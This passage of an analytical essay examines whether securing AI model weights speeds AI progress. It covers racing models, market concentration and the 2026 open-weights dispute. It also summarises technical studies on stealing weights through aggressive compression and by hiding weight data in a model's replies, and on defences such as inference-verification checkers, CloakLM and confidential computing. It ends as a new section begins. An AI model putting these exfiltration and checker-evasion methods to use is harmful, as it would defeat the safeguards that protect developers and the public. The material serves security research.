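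effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The effective hazard is the constant risk of disaster that would give racing the same value as it has in the model. The right-hand side is the growth in profit that the firms give up by slowing down together. For example, if safety advances at half of top speed and joint racing would raise profits by 10 percent a year, slowing down becomes worthwhile once the effective hazard reaches 5 percent a year.

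In the model, firms race when the risk is low. When the risk is high, a firm that is ahead advances to a chosen distance beyond safety, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The model doesn't include theft, but a rival could catch up by stealing the leader's weights, which would end the pause early, so weight security would make the pause longer. When the risk is low, there is no pause to extend, and the leader uses any extra lead to go faster.

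Leaders may also misjudge the risk. A company that wrongly believes its AI models are harmless will act as it would in the low-risk case, and a longer lead won't make it careful. The theoretical argument for security is therefore strongest when the leader already takes the danger seriously.

Gan puts numbers on the value of a lead in the same model of two countries. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction δ (delta) of the capability gap each month. If the leader stops with a gap of G, and the follower's own research runs at a steady speed a, the follower catches up after

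ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

Diffusion slows as the gap between follower and leader closes, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, after accounting for growth in computing power. Halving δ raises this to nearly 15 months.

| | Catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses for 12 months | Chance of catastrophe if the leader pauses for as long as it safely can |
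| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal diffusion | 12 months | 29 percent | 29 percent |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months | 25 percent | 18 percent |

Most of the benefit depends on the leader's response. Halving diffusion reduces the chance of catastrophe by 11.2 percentage points, and 6.9 of those points come from the leader using its extra room to pause for longer.

Gan intends the halving of diffusion to represent better protection of algorithmic secrets, so the figures don't measure the value of securing weights. Weight theft is only one way for knowledge to reach a follower, and stopping it might reduce diffusion by much less than half. The follower in this model also races at full speed regardless of what it stands to gain. The calculation therefore includes the extra time that security gives the leader but leaves out the increase in the stake. The simple contest model does the reverse,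 so neither model can show which effect is larger.

A leader might also respond to greater safety by taking more risk, which economists call risk compensation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* shows how this could work when safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If the labs kept to their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But at that speed, each month of delay now prevents less danger, so the labs raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements the paper considers, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain.

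A company that had held back a model for fear of theft could respond similarly once its weights were secure. The fraction of the safety gain it gives back might be quite different, because weight security makes misuse by thieves less likely but doesn't help anyone learn to control a model. In this theoretical model, risk compensation leaves the labs safer than before, but it still counts as a positive capability externality.

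### Rivals who can no longer steal

A rival that can't steal the leader's model may resort to sabotage or military force instead of racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for an American project to build superintelligence. America's adversaries may keep pace with the project if espionage works, and the project may provoke military intervention if espionage fails. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to respond to any bid for sole dominance with sabotage, from cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centres.

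The threat of sabotage would reduce the stake in winning. Suppose that when theft fails, the loser manages to wreck the winner's advantage with probability q, leaving neither side ahead. The stake becomes

(1 − s)(1 − q)(V + D).

In the original example, cutting s from 0.8 to 0.2 raised the stake from 32 to 128. If the same change also raised q from zero to 0.75, the stake would be back to 0.8 × 0.25 × 160 = 32. Better security would then have replaced theft with sabotage without making anyone race harder. That might slow AI down, but few people would consider it a success for safety.

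Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless want states to secure model weights so that terrorists and other rogue actors can't get them. Those groups aren't competing to build the most advanced AI, so stopping them barely changes what a company or government gains by beating its main rival. In the formula, s is the chance that this rival steals the weights. RAND's SL3 measures aim to stop crime syndicates and insiders, so they would leave s almost unchanged in a race between states. The racing objection applies mainly to SL4 and SL5, which are meant to stop attackers who are themselves in the race.

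## Policy argument: whether security favours a few closed developers

Few companies could reach SL4 or SL5 alone. Critics of strong security worry that it will leave advanced AI to a few rich, closed developers and give them a respectable reason to oppose anyone who publishes weights. Those developers might slow down because they have fewer rivals, or speed up because they control more of the chips, and everyone else would have less to build on.

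Nobody has measured these effects. People argue about them in policy papers, company policies and open letters, which are good evidence of what their writers want and how they reason, but not of how security affects a market.

### What security costs a small developer

A company has to design an isolated network and write monitoring software whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so much of the cost of security is fixed. Some invented figures show how this could thin out a market. Suppose customers pay AI developers $65 billion a year in total, shared equally, and each developer spends $10 billion a year on everything except security. If security costs each developer another F billion, the market can support at most

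65/(10 + F)

developers. That means six if security is free, and still six if it costs $200 million. But Ladish guessed that SL5 might take a third of a company's budget. F would then be 5, and the market could support only four.

The same $200 million would take half of a developer's $400 million budget. But a developer that size would pay it only if it needed the protection, and spy agencies have little reason to steal models far behind the best. The cost therefore falls hardest on developers whose models are worth stealing but whose sales are too small to cover it.

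The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that building security into a data centre from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. That favours companies rich enough to build their own data centres. A small developer that rents computing power depends on its cloud provider's security, but renting can also help it, because the provider can secure one data centre and spread the cost over many customers.

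A law could make developers pay for security measures they wouldn't adopt voluntarily. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four ways to improve security at AI companies and look for lessons in seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities and health records. They warn that overly strict standards could favour wealthy companies and keep smaller ones out of the market.

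| Approach | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government-enforced standards for high-risk developers | High | High |
| Security conditions for selling AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements of the total burden, and they don't show who carries it. A heavy burden on five large companies needn't shut any developer out. Mitch and colleagues want requirements to match each company's risk and its ability to comply, so a startup with a weak model would have little to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, similarly recommends that whoever decides which developers must submit risk analyses should try to spare the smaller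 ones.

Exemptions like these protect companies only while they stay small. A startup would face the full requirements just as its model became good enough to compete with the leading developers.

### Who gets the government's help

Some of what SL5 requires is hard to buy. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, lists work on hardware, software, people, facilities and security operations, and wants the National Security Agency to help develop better ways of auditing code for attacks, which can run to billions of lines. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified settings, data centre standards rarely recommend enough protection against stray signals. A company without government contacts may therefore struggle to find people who know how to provide it.

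A government that offers such help has to choose whom to help first, and will probably start with the companies whose models matter most to it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to give American AI labs the option of SL5, which could be put in place within three to six months of a decision to use it. The project also aims to produce a roadmap and a standard, which would help latecomers if they had access to them, but security clearances and expert government testers are harder to share.

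Not every developer would need the most secure facilities. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes how engineers could use proven technology to build a data centre for running models. But its fixed software and limited connections make it unsuitable for general use, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. If SL5 facilities stay that specialised, they could entrench a few government suppliers without changing the ordinary market much.

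Close relations with officials can also slow a company down. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that the government had asked it to stagger the release of its newest model to allow for safety evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

### Secrecy and outside checks

A company that tightens security may also tell outsiders less about its models. Anthropic used to promise that all staff with regular clearance would see its full risk reports, which describe how dangerous it thinks its models are. Since July 2026 it has promised the full text to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal redactions to the rest. It says some of the information is sensitive enough to need tighter internal limits, especially as the company grows. Anthropic may also remove details of its training methods from the public version.

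Anthropic has tried to limit the damage to outside scrutiny. If it heavily redacts a report on a model that can automate AI research, at least one outside reviewer must see every section, with nothing removed except for legal reasons. Reviewers can publish their criticisms and say whether they think the redactions were justified. They can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, but Anthropic chooses them, subject to approval by a trust that helps govern the company.

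Nobody could reconstruct a model's weights from a risk report, so most of this secrecy protects ideas rather than weights. Weight security by itself has a narrower drawback, which is that it restricts some independent safety research. This research involves examining a model's internal workings or training it further, which an ordinary customer interface doesn't allow. Independent researchers can do this freely on open models, but on a closed model they need the developer's permission and probably its supervision.

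### A national lead and the case for one project

Many people who want strict security see it as a way to keep their country ahead and gain the time for caution that tlevin hoped a larger lead would provide. A single company won't accept security that slows its research by 10 percent if its competitors continue at full speed. The country would still gain if every company accepted it, because having a lead while moving at 90 percent speed is better than moving at full speed without one.

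This argument accepts that security slows the leader but relies on it slowing foreign rivals much more. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a related case by comparing two scenarios. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, which gives democracies time to set rules for AI and a stronger position in safety talks with China. In the other, the gap is only a few months, and companies on both sides feel pressure to release models without careful testing.

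Anthropic says China can keep up because of skilled researchers, distillation, and American chips that Chinese labs smuggle in or use in foreign data centres. It doesn't mention weight theft as a cause. If that is right, better weight security would add little to the American lead at first, though theft would become more tempting if the United States blocked the other routes.

The favourable scenario also has only a few labs at the frontier, all of them American, and Anthropic would presumably be one of them. The future Anthropic hopes for includes much of the concentration that critics fear, though this doesn't show that its concern about China is insincere.

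Some people would go further and merge the leading Western developers into one project, which the government could guard more easily. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports on a 12-month investigation into how to set up and secure such a project, which included interviews with more than 100 specialists, among them former state hackers and executives at leading labs. The investigation found severe weaknesses in the security and management of frontier AI, so a merged project would not be secure at the start.

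A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, but it would be a more tempting target and might provoke attacks earlier. It would also bring more people and buildings into one organisation, and each gives spies another way in. Opponents of a single project think the government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. Supporters reply that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, and that more people would know the secrets.

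To illustrate the weakest-project argument, suppose five projects have equally good models and each has a 10 percent chance of losing its weights this year. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one project loses them is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 percent. A merged project would be safer even if its risk were 30 percent. But if government help cut each project's risk to 2 percent, the combined risk would fall to about 10 percent, and the merged project would be safer only if its risk were lower than that. The argument also weakens if the worst-guarded project has a much poorer model, because a thief who robs that project gets only that model.

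The main objection to a merger is the power it would give to one organisation. There would be no competitor left with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and it would have less reason to sell its best models. At worst, whoever controlled it could seize power permanently.

People also disagree about how a merger would affect the pace of AI. Pooling chips might speed up research, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might slow it down. Some critics compare AI with nuclear fusion, where they think progress almost stopped because governments put too much of the money into one reactor design. Others think fusion stalled because it needed better magnets and materials. The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to the effects of a merger because hardly anyone in the West had been working on an atomic bomb before it began.

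### The 2026 dispute over open weights

In July 2026, American officials were considering sanctions and a trade blacklist against Chinese makers of open-weight models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. According to The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, the government backed off for the time being after objections from Silicon Valley.

The best-known objection was Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the letter had 25 signatories at first. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic never did, and Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 signatories.

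The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying to train one. Competition then lowers prices, and customers don't get locked in to one supplier. They concede that a developer can't recall a model after releasing the weights, and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they think open models are often safer because many people can find and fix their faults, and because defenders need models as capable as those hackers use.

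The letter's signatories mainly ask the government not to restrict open models too early. The letter does not oppose protecting weights that a company wants to keep private, and its warning that closed models "can be breached" is a reason to guard them better. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* points out that the signatories also do not want every model to be open.

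Anthropic replied three days later, according to the timeline in Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never sought to ban open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. Anthropic agreed with much of what the letter said about access, competition and customer control. It said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not address its main fears, because terrorists would ignore the ban and the Chinese government could build a dangerous model in secret. It called instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

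The two sides disagreed most clearly about whether wide access would help defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubted that it would, especially in biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a vaccine took years. The Center for AI Safety makes the same point. The signatories' example was cybersecurity, so both sides could be right about the field they had in mind.

Both sides also had money at stake. Shepard (2026) noted that more open models could mean more chip sales for Nvidia, which backed the letter. Cheap Chinese models put pressure on Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices, and The Decoder relayed a *New York Times* report that both companies were privately lobbying to restrict those models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. The report doesn't strictly contradict Amodei, because Anthropic could have sought some restrictions without wanting a ban on all open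 models, but it makes the public statement weaker evidence of what the company wanted. According to Tom's Hardware, opponents of a ban on Chinese models, including David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, said it would give the leading American labs a monopoly.

Even the compulsory tests could favour closed developers. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters or limit access, and can fix problems that appear later. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filters, so the same test would probably stop more open releases. That is fair if the danger is real, but it would still leave more of the market to closed companies.

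That summer, the White House's voluntary framework for AI developers instead took a hands-off approach to open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* criticised open models' exemption from testing, saying that these models arguably pose the greatest risks.

### Securing a model and then publishing it

A company can guard a new model for six months while it runs tests, then let anyone download it. If a thief gets the weights during those six months, the company loses the chance to decide whether to release them. Security therefore preserves the company's choice between publishing the weights and keeping them private.

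A US rule on exporting AI, which the government later withdrew, set strict security standards for storing the weights of powerful closed models abroad but exempted open-weight models, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. A company could therefore have avoided the storage rules by releasing its model's weights. Under one proposal for preventing a monopoly, the leading developer would guard its best model but would have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power.

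Security is harder to separate from secrecy when a company justifies it by the danger of its model. A company that says criminals must not steal its model can't consistently publish it, because the same criminals could then download it. A company that guards its model only to protect sales could publish it without contradicting itself. The decision not to publish is the main thing that entrenches closed developers, but the case for strong security gives a company a reason for that decision.

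*Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues against treating openness as all or nothing, found no common standard for when developers should release advanced models openly. Each company must decide for itself when open release is no longer too dangerous, and a company that earns money from a closed model has a reason to delay that decision.

This affects how much of a follower's delay to attribute to security. Suppose a company would have published its model's weights after 12 months, and better security prevents a theft in month three. A follower that would have used the stolen weights loses at most nine months. If the company then decides never to publish, the follower may wait much longer, but the extra delay comes from that decision, not from security.

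### Security without rivalry

Anthropic's policy also suggests a way to protect weights without treating every other developer as a threat. It recommends that once AI can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams, developers across the industry should be able to make a strong case that even attackers backed by a leading state couldn't use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require roughly SL4. But developers would need to defend only against attackers outside a credible safety regime covering the industry.

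The reasoning seems to be that a competitor bound by the same safety rules would add little danger even if it obtained the model. Security would serve to contain a dangerous technology, not to preserve anyone's lead. Anthropic doesn't suggest that members share their weights, and members would still have commercial reasons not to.

The clause may change little if only some developers join. Suppose two American companies join the regime but China doesn't. Both companies still need defences against Chinese spies, and those defences will also keep them out of each other's systems, so each has as much to lose by finishing second as it did before. If China joined, the strongest remaining attackers might be crime syndicates, and SL3 might be enough. That would cost less, leave more room for small developers and add less to the incentive to race.

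Anthropic hasn't promised any of this. It says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations alone, and a regime that governments would trust with their most dangerous models doesn't yet exist. The rules for joining would also matter, because existing members could keep out competitors if they decided whom to admit. Newcomers would have a way in if the regime accepted any developer that met the safety requirements.

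## Technical experiments: what research on weight theft and defence produces

Security specialists expect little direct spillover because of the kind of work they do. That expectation can be checked against published experiments on stealing and protecting weights. For the most part, the results do not make models cheaper to train or run, or improve their performance, and the people who build models have not adopted them. A study of compression is the hardest to judge, because AI companies also want smaller models.

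### Compressing weights to steal them

A thief who has broken into a server that runs a model still has to get an enormous file of weights out unnoticed. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how small that file can be made. Two of its four authors, Hendrycks and Mazeika, had asked safety researchers in an earlier paper to check their work for capabilities externalities.

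Compression stores each weight in fewer bits, which loses some detail. Commercial methods have to leave the model ready to run quickly, but a thief can wait, so Brown and colleagues dropped that requirement. In their method, the thief expands the file back to its full size after the theft and then repairs the damage with some further training.

They tested this on two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have 1.5 and 7 billion weights. For comparison, they used AQLM, a leading compression method designed to let models run quickly. The scores below come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 percent.

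| Model and uncompressed score | Bits per weight | Theft-oriented method | AQLM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B, 56.5 | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, 56.5 | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, 56.5 | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, 70.5 | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, 70.5 | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, 70.5 | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

The original weights take 16 bits each. Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model lost less than two points after repair training on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the text its developers had used to train it. Brown and colleagues call this sixteenfold compression, but 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14.

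The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits, and at 3 bits the new method had no advantage over AQLM. This may be because the larger model got only a twentieth as much repair training. So only one small model supports the claim that a thief can compress weights with little loss of performance.

The evidence for compression beyond a hundredfold is weaker still. Brown and colleagues compressed Meta's Llama-3-70B by a factor of 160 and found that the restored weights stayed close to the originals, but they didn't fully test whether the model still worked.

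Their estimate of how long a theft would take is a simple division:

days needed = compressed size ÷ data the thief can smuggle out per day.

The thief hides the stolen weights in the model's ordinary replies to accounts the thief controls. Under the paper's assumptions, stealing a model roughly the size of GPT-4 takes 118 days without compression if each of the model's users receives some text and one image a day. The theft takes less than four days with 32-fold compression, and about eight with the 14-fold compression that worked on the small model. If users receive only text, it takes over 16 years without compression and about six months with 32-fold compression.

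The drop from months to days therefore depends on both compression and what the model sends its users. The estimate also favours the thief by assuming a fixed 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, however active the thief is, and by ignoring the computing work of compressing the model on a hacked server.

### Why AI companies want compression but not this kind

Companies have strong reasons to shrink their models. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, has a trillion weights, according to *BiSCo-LLM* (2026), a study of compression for ordinary use. At 16 bits each, those weights would not fit on ten of Nvidia's B200 chips, but at one bit each they would fit on one. Shrinking the weights also reduces the data that must move between a chip and its memory, which often limits how fast a model can answer. Assistants that run on phones need small models even more.

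The theft-oriented method offers none of these savings. Dropping the limits on decompression makes it better for theft but nearly useless for fast serving, because once the thief has expanded and repaired the model, it is as large as before, needs as many chips, and performs slightly worse. A company could perhaps use the method to send a model over a very slow connection, but it could also wait for the full file.

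Commercial researchers had also gone further independently. *BTC-LLM* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compressed models to between 1.11 and 0.7 bits per weight in a form that runs efficiently on standard hardware. *UltraSketchLLM* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reached half a bit per weight with little delay. Both papers appeared seven months before the theft study, so neither could have drawn on it. Other researchers are trying to save memory without changing the weights, as in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026).

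If anything, knowledge passed from capabilities research to security research, since Brown and colleagues adapted their method from additive quantization, the family of techniques behind AQLM. They found hints that larger models are easier to compress, which is the finding most likely to interest commercial researchers. It might encourage someone to try harder to compress a very large model, but people who build such models already had good reason to try. The spillover is therefore probably positive and tiny, though less than a year after publication it is too early to rule out a larger one.

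The study also tested three defences on small models. The first was extra training that made the weights harder to compress, but only by 3 to 10 percent, which would lengthen a four-day theft to at most four and a half days. This training might also hinder a company that wanted to compress its own model for customers, so it could slightly slow AI capabilities.

Another defence keeps rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues showed that a thief could largely undo this for a single layer easily. Recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

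They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip, and they could still read it perfectly after further training on 1.2 million tokens. But a thief who used their compression method might train on a billion tokens, and they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A watermark can help the owner prove a theft but can't prevent one, and it doesn't show anyone how to build a better model.

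### Checking a model's replies for hidden data

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how to defend against the same kind of theft. It assumes that an attacker controls the server running the model and can alter the model's replies to carry pieces of the weights.

One defence relies on how a language model generates text. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software uses a random number to pick one. If the company records the seed used to generate these random numbers, a second, trusted server can repeat the calculation and should nearly always pick the same token. Tiny rounding differences between chips could change the choice at only about 2 percent of positions, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to hide the stolen data in those positions.

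The amount of hidden data then has a ceiling. If the checker would accept k different tokens at some position, that position can carry at most

log₂ k bits.

A token chosen freely from the model's whole vocabulary carries about 16 bits, a token chosen from two options carries one bit, and a token with no alternative carries zero. If 2 percent of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow only one, the average is 0.02 bits per token, or about 0.125 percent of the 16 bits that a free choice carries.

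A real checker has to be more tolerant than that. Rinberg and colleagues tested four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest model, the attacker could send less than 0.5 percent of the data they could have sent without the checker, so a theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days. The 0.5 percent figure is an upper limit, so a real attacker would probably get less past the checker.

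False alarms could be a problem. The paper gives their rate as below 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. A company that generates a billion tokens a day and checks all of them would get up to ten million false alarms a day at the first rate and 100,000 at the second. Either way, staff would have to look for patterns across many tokens, and Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how.

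Checking a reply takes much less computation than writing it, because the second server can process the finished reply all at once. The researchers estimate that checking is three to five times more efficient for short texts. The company also needs to check only a random sample. If 1 percent of replies carry hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. If a company rechecks 4 percent of its output at a quarter of the cost of generating it, the checks add 1 percent to its computing bill.

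This research also has a use outside security, because the same system can detect when a model runs incorrectly for innocent reasons, such as a software bug. A closely related method can detect within 300 tokens whether somebody has swapped in a 4-bit compressed version of the model. Customers could get more reliable answers as a result, but the model would be no more capable. One of the paper's authors works at Anthropic, and the acknowledgements mention lessons from using the scheme in real settings, so the scheme has had some uptake, but for security and quality control.

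Checking model outputs for hidden data could slow companies down in one way, by limiting their use of speculative decoding. Many companies use this technique, in which a small model drafts text that a large model then approves, and it often makes text generation 1.5 to 2.5 times faster. The main experiments left it out, and some versions of it would let an attacker hide more data. A company might have to choose between the fastest version and the strictest check.

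The guarantee also depends on assumptions made in the experiments: that the attacker doesn't control the second server, tamper with the records, predict which replies the company will check, or have another way to get data out.

### Protecting models on other people's computers

AI companies often run their models on rented chips. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a defence meant to protect weights from someone who can read a chip's memory or tap its connections but hasn't broken into the software that runs the model. Weights are normally stored in long, orderly stretches of memory, which makes a raw copy easy to piece together. CloakLM scatters them and fills idle connections with meaningless traffic.

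Jain and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Without protection, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model from raw memory in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. They also simulated a tap on the connection between processor and chip, and recovered a copy of a simple yes-or-no classifier. CloakLM reduced the copy's accuracy from about 90 percent to about 50, no better than guessing.

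The protected models answered as fast as before. With the extra traffic switched on, loading took about 9 seconds for the smallest model and 36 for the largest, and each reshuffle took between 1.5 and 3 seconds. CloakLM therefore has a small overhead and no performance benefit. The finding that scattered weights don't slow a model down might interest engineers who design memory systems, but it only shows that a tidy layout matters less than they thought.

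These tests used existing attacks, and a thief who knew about CloakLM might find a better one. CloakLM gives no protection if the attacker controls the machine's operating system. Jain and colleagues present it as a way to make theft more expensive.

Confidential computing, one of RAND's SL4 measures, aims to hide a model even from the owner of the machine. Current Nvidia chips encrypt data as it travels between processors, but the weights are unencrypted in the chip's own memory, where access controls keep others out. The common claim that confidential computing keeps data encrypted in use is therefore only partly true of these chips.

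*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same machine's performance with protection on and off. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports similar tests on a newer chip, the B300.

| Study | Chip and task | Speed lost to protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, running models, well configured | 1 to 3 percent |
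| Asad and Grunseid | B200, running models, poorly suited software or tasks | 30 to 40 percent |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | 10 to 13 percent |
| Yin and Wang | B300, basic matrix arithmetic | 0.2 percent |
| Yin and Wang | B300, running models before fixes | 13 to 27 percent |

The chips calculate almost as fast with protection as without it. The delay comes from moving data and instructions across the protected boundary. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) likewise reports a fairly steady loss of speed on an older chip, the H100. The larger of the two models it tested reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

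The problem may get worse as chips improve. Yin and Wang found that the same software lost about 10 percent of its performance on a slower chip and 26 percent on the B300, because everything except the protected connection had become faster. Their figures mostly come from single runs made during brief access to the machine. Both pairs of researchers also work for companies with an interest in confidential computing, though Yin and Wang's results are unfavourable to it.

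Engineers who reduce these losses learn a lot about running models efficiently, so a direct spillover seems most likely here. But much of what they learn applies only to protected machines. vLLM, a popular program for running models, normally prepares each step while still sending out the results of the last one. Yin and Wang found that this overlap saves about 3 milliseconds per step on an unprotected B300 but adds about 4 on a protected one. Turning it off recovered 57 percent of the lost speed on the protected machine, but would slow down an ordinary one.

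Asad and Grunseid found a partial exception. Each instruction that the main processor sends to a protected chip takes an extra 12 millionths of a second, so they combined about 181 instructions into one bundle. In an artificial test, this cut the slowdown from protection from 141 percent to 4 percent. It also made the unprotected chip about 5 percent faster. But Jain and colleagues note that commercial systems already rely on such bundles, so companies didn't need security research to discover them.

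Confidential computing simply slows training down. A run that would take 100 days might take 10 to 15 days longer. The slowdown could be quite different for a leading model, because Asad and Grunseid tested eight chips in one machine, while a leading developer trains on many thousands.

### Whether protection opens new markets

A tool that doesn't improve a model could still let a company use the model in more places. Suppose a company runs its models on 100,000 trusted chips and could rent another 20,000 from a provider it doesn't trust. If protection reduces the rented chips' output by 3 percent, they do the work of 19,400 chips, and even at 30 percent they do the work of 14,000. Whether the company is willing to use the rented chips matters far more than the exact overhead.

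The company could then serve more customers, or move some of its own chips from serving to training. It might also win customers, such as hospitals and banks, that don't want the owner of a data centre to see their data. More income would pay for larger models, which would indirectly advance capabilities.

Confidential computing adds capacity only when it lets a developer use chips it would otherwise have refused to use. Jain and colleagues say that most models already run on hardware without confidential computing, much of it rented. For the companies running those models, the tools make an existing practice safer but add no capacity.

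Foreign data centres are the most obvious example and the hardest to protect. The owner or the host government can open the machine and examine the chip. The weights are readable in the chip's memory, so someone with enough skill and equipment might still get them. CloakLM would make the stolen weights harder to piece together, but it relies on a trustworthy operating system. Yin and Wang also found that a customer who rents several connected B300s can't yet verify the software that controls the links between them.

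So the tools may persuade a company to put an ordinary commercial model on foreign hardware more readily than its best one. None of the performance studies tested whether the protection would hold against a government. Asad and Grunseid explicitly assumed that it would and measured only its effect on performance.

### AI that finds flaws in software

Most of these experiments produce ways to protect a model without making it more capable. AI that finds software flaws is different, because the protection depends on the model's capabilities. A developer can use such a model to fix flaws in the systems that guard model weights, but a model that understands code well enough to do this is also useful for writing software and attacking it.

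Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured what happened when some companies got such a model before others. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave some large American organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Mosk compared 13 of them with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's rules excluded, over the six months before and after the launch.

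The organisations with access disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than if their numbers had followed the Chinese trend. That is about 36 more flaws per organisation per month than the usual 29. Disclosures of serious flaws rose by about 150 percent. Companies took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported, so the extra discoveries don't seem to have overwhelmed their engineers.

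The size of the increase depends heavily on the comparison group. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40 percent, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. That comparison had to end in May, before Anthropic gave more organisations access, so it may have missed part of the effect. Chinese firms, however, are smaller and follow different disclosure rules.

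Attackers weren't clearly worse off. The share of disclosed flaws they exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number they exploited did not change relative to the other large firms. The share probably fell because defenders were disclosing many flaws that attackers weren't using. Mosk couldn't observe whether customers installed the repairs, and the study didn't look at theft of model weights. It is still relevant to weight security because the group included Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, whose products AI developers depend on.

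Mosk reports that Anthropic didn't train the model specifically to find flaws. The skill came from better reasoning about code and a greater ability to work on its own. In this case, progress in general capability produced the security tool, and giving the finished model to defenders did not make it more capable.

The direct spillover would be large, however, if a developer trained a model for this purpose, as with research on getting AI to write secure code. Teaching the model to understand large programs, guess where they might fail and test those guesses would probably make it a better programmer too. The same training would also help thieves. In one government test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

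Even using an existing model to secure software has an indirect effect on AI capabilities. If companies will pay for this service, developers earn more from models that are good at code and have more reason to improve them. A fund that wants to support weight security without advancing AI could pay for access controls, or for engineers who use an existing model to check a developer's systems. It should be more careful about paying anyone to train a model that is better at finding software flaws.

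### From a result to the pace of a field

Experiments are good evidence of what knowledge this research produces. Anyone can read the compression study and see that the repaired model takes no less compute to run, or test a setting for protected chips on an ordinary chip and see it slow down. For most of the work described here, such evidence supports a near-zero direct spillover much more strongly than a security specialist's opinion does.

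But published studies are not a fair sample of what security teams learn. If engineers at a leading company found a way to protect a training run that also made it 5 percent cheaper, the company would have a good reason to keep it secret. The published tests also used fairly small models and few chips, while the hardest engineering problems at SL5 will involve whole data centres.

Technical experiments also can't show whether a company will rent more chips or train a larger model once its weights are safer, or how much strict security slows its researchers. Evidence of those effects has to come from what AI companies have promised and done.

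## Company records: research slowed and scaling permitted

Strict security may slow a developer's researchers, but it may also remove the developer's reason for holding back a larger model. Company policies, risk reports and outside reviews offer some evidence on both effects. They show that leading developers kept scaling with security that could not stop a capable state from stealing their model weights. No developer appears to have published measurements of how much its security slows research.

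### How strict security would slow researchers

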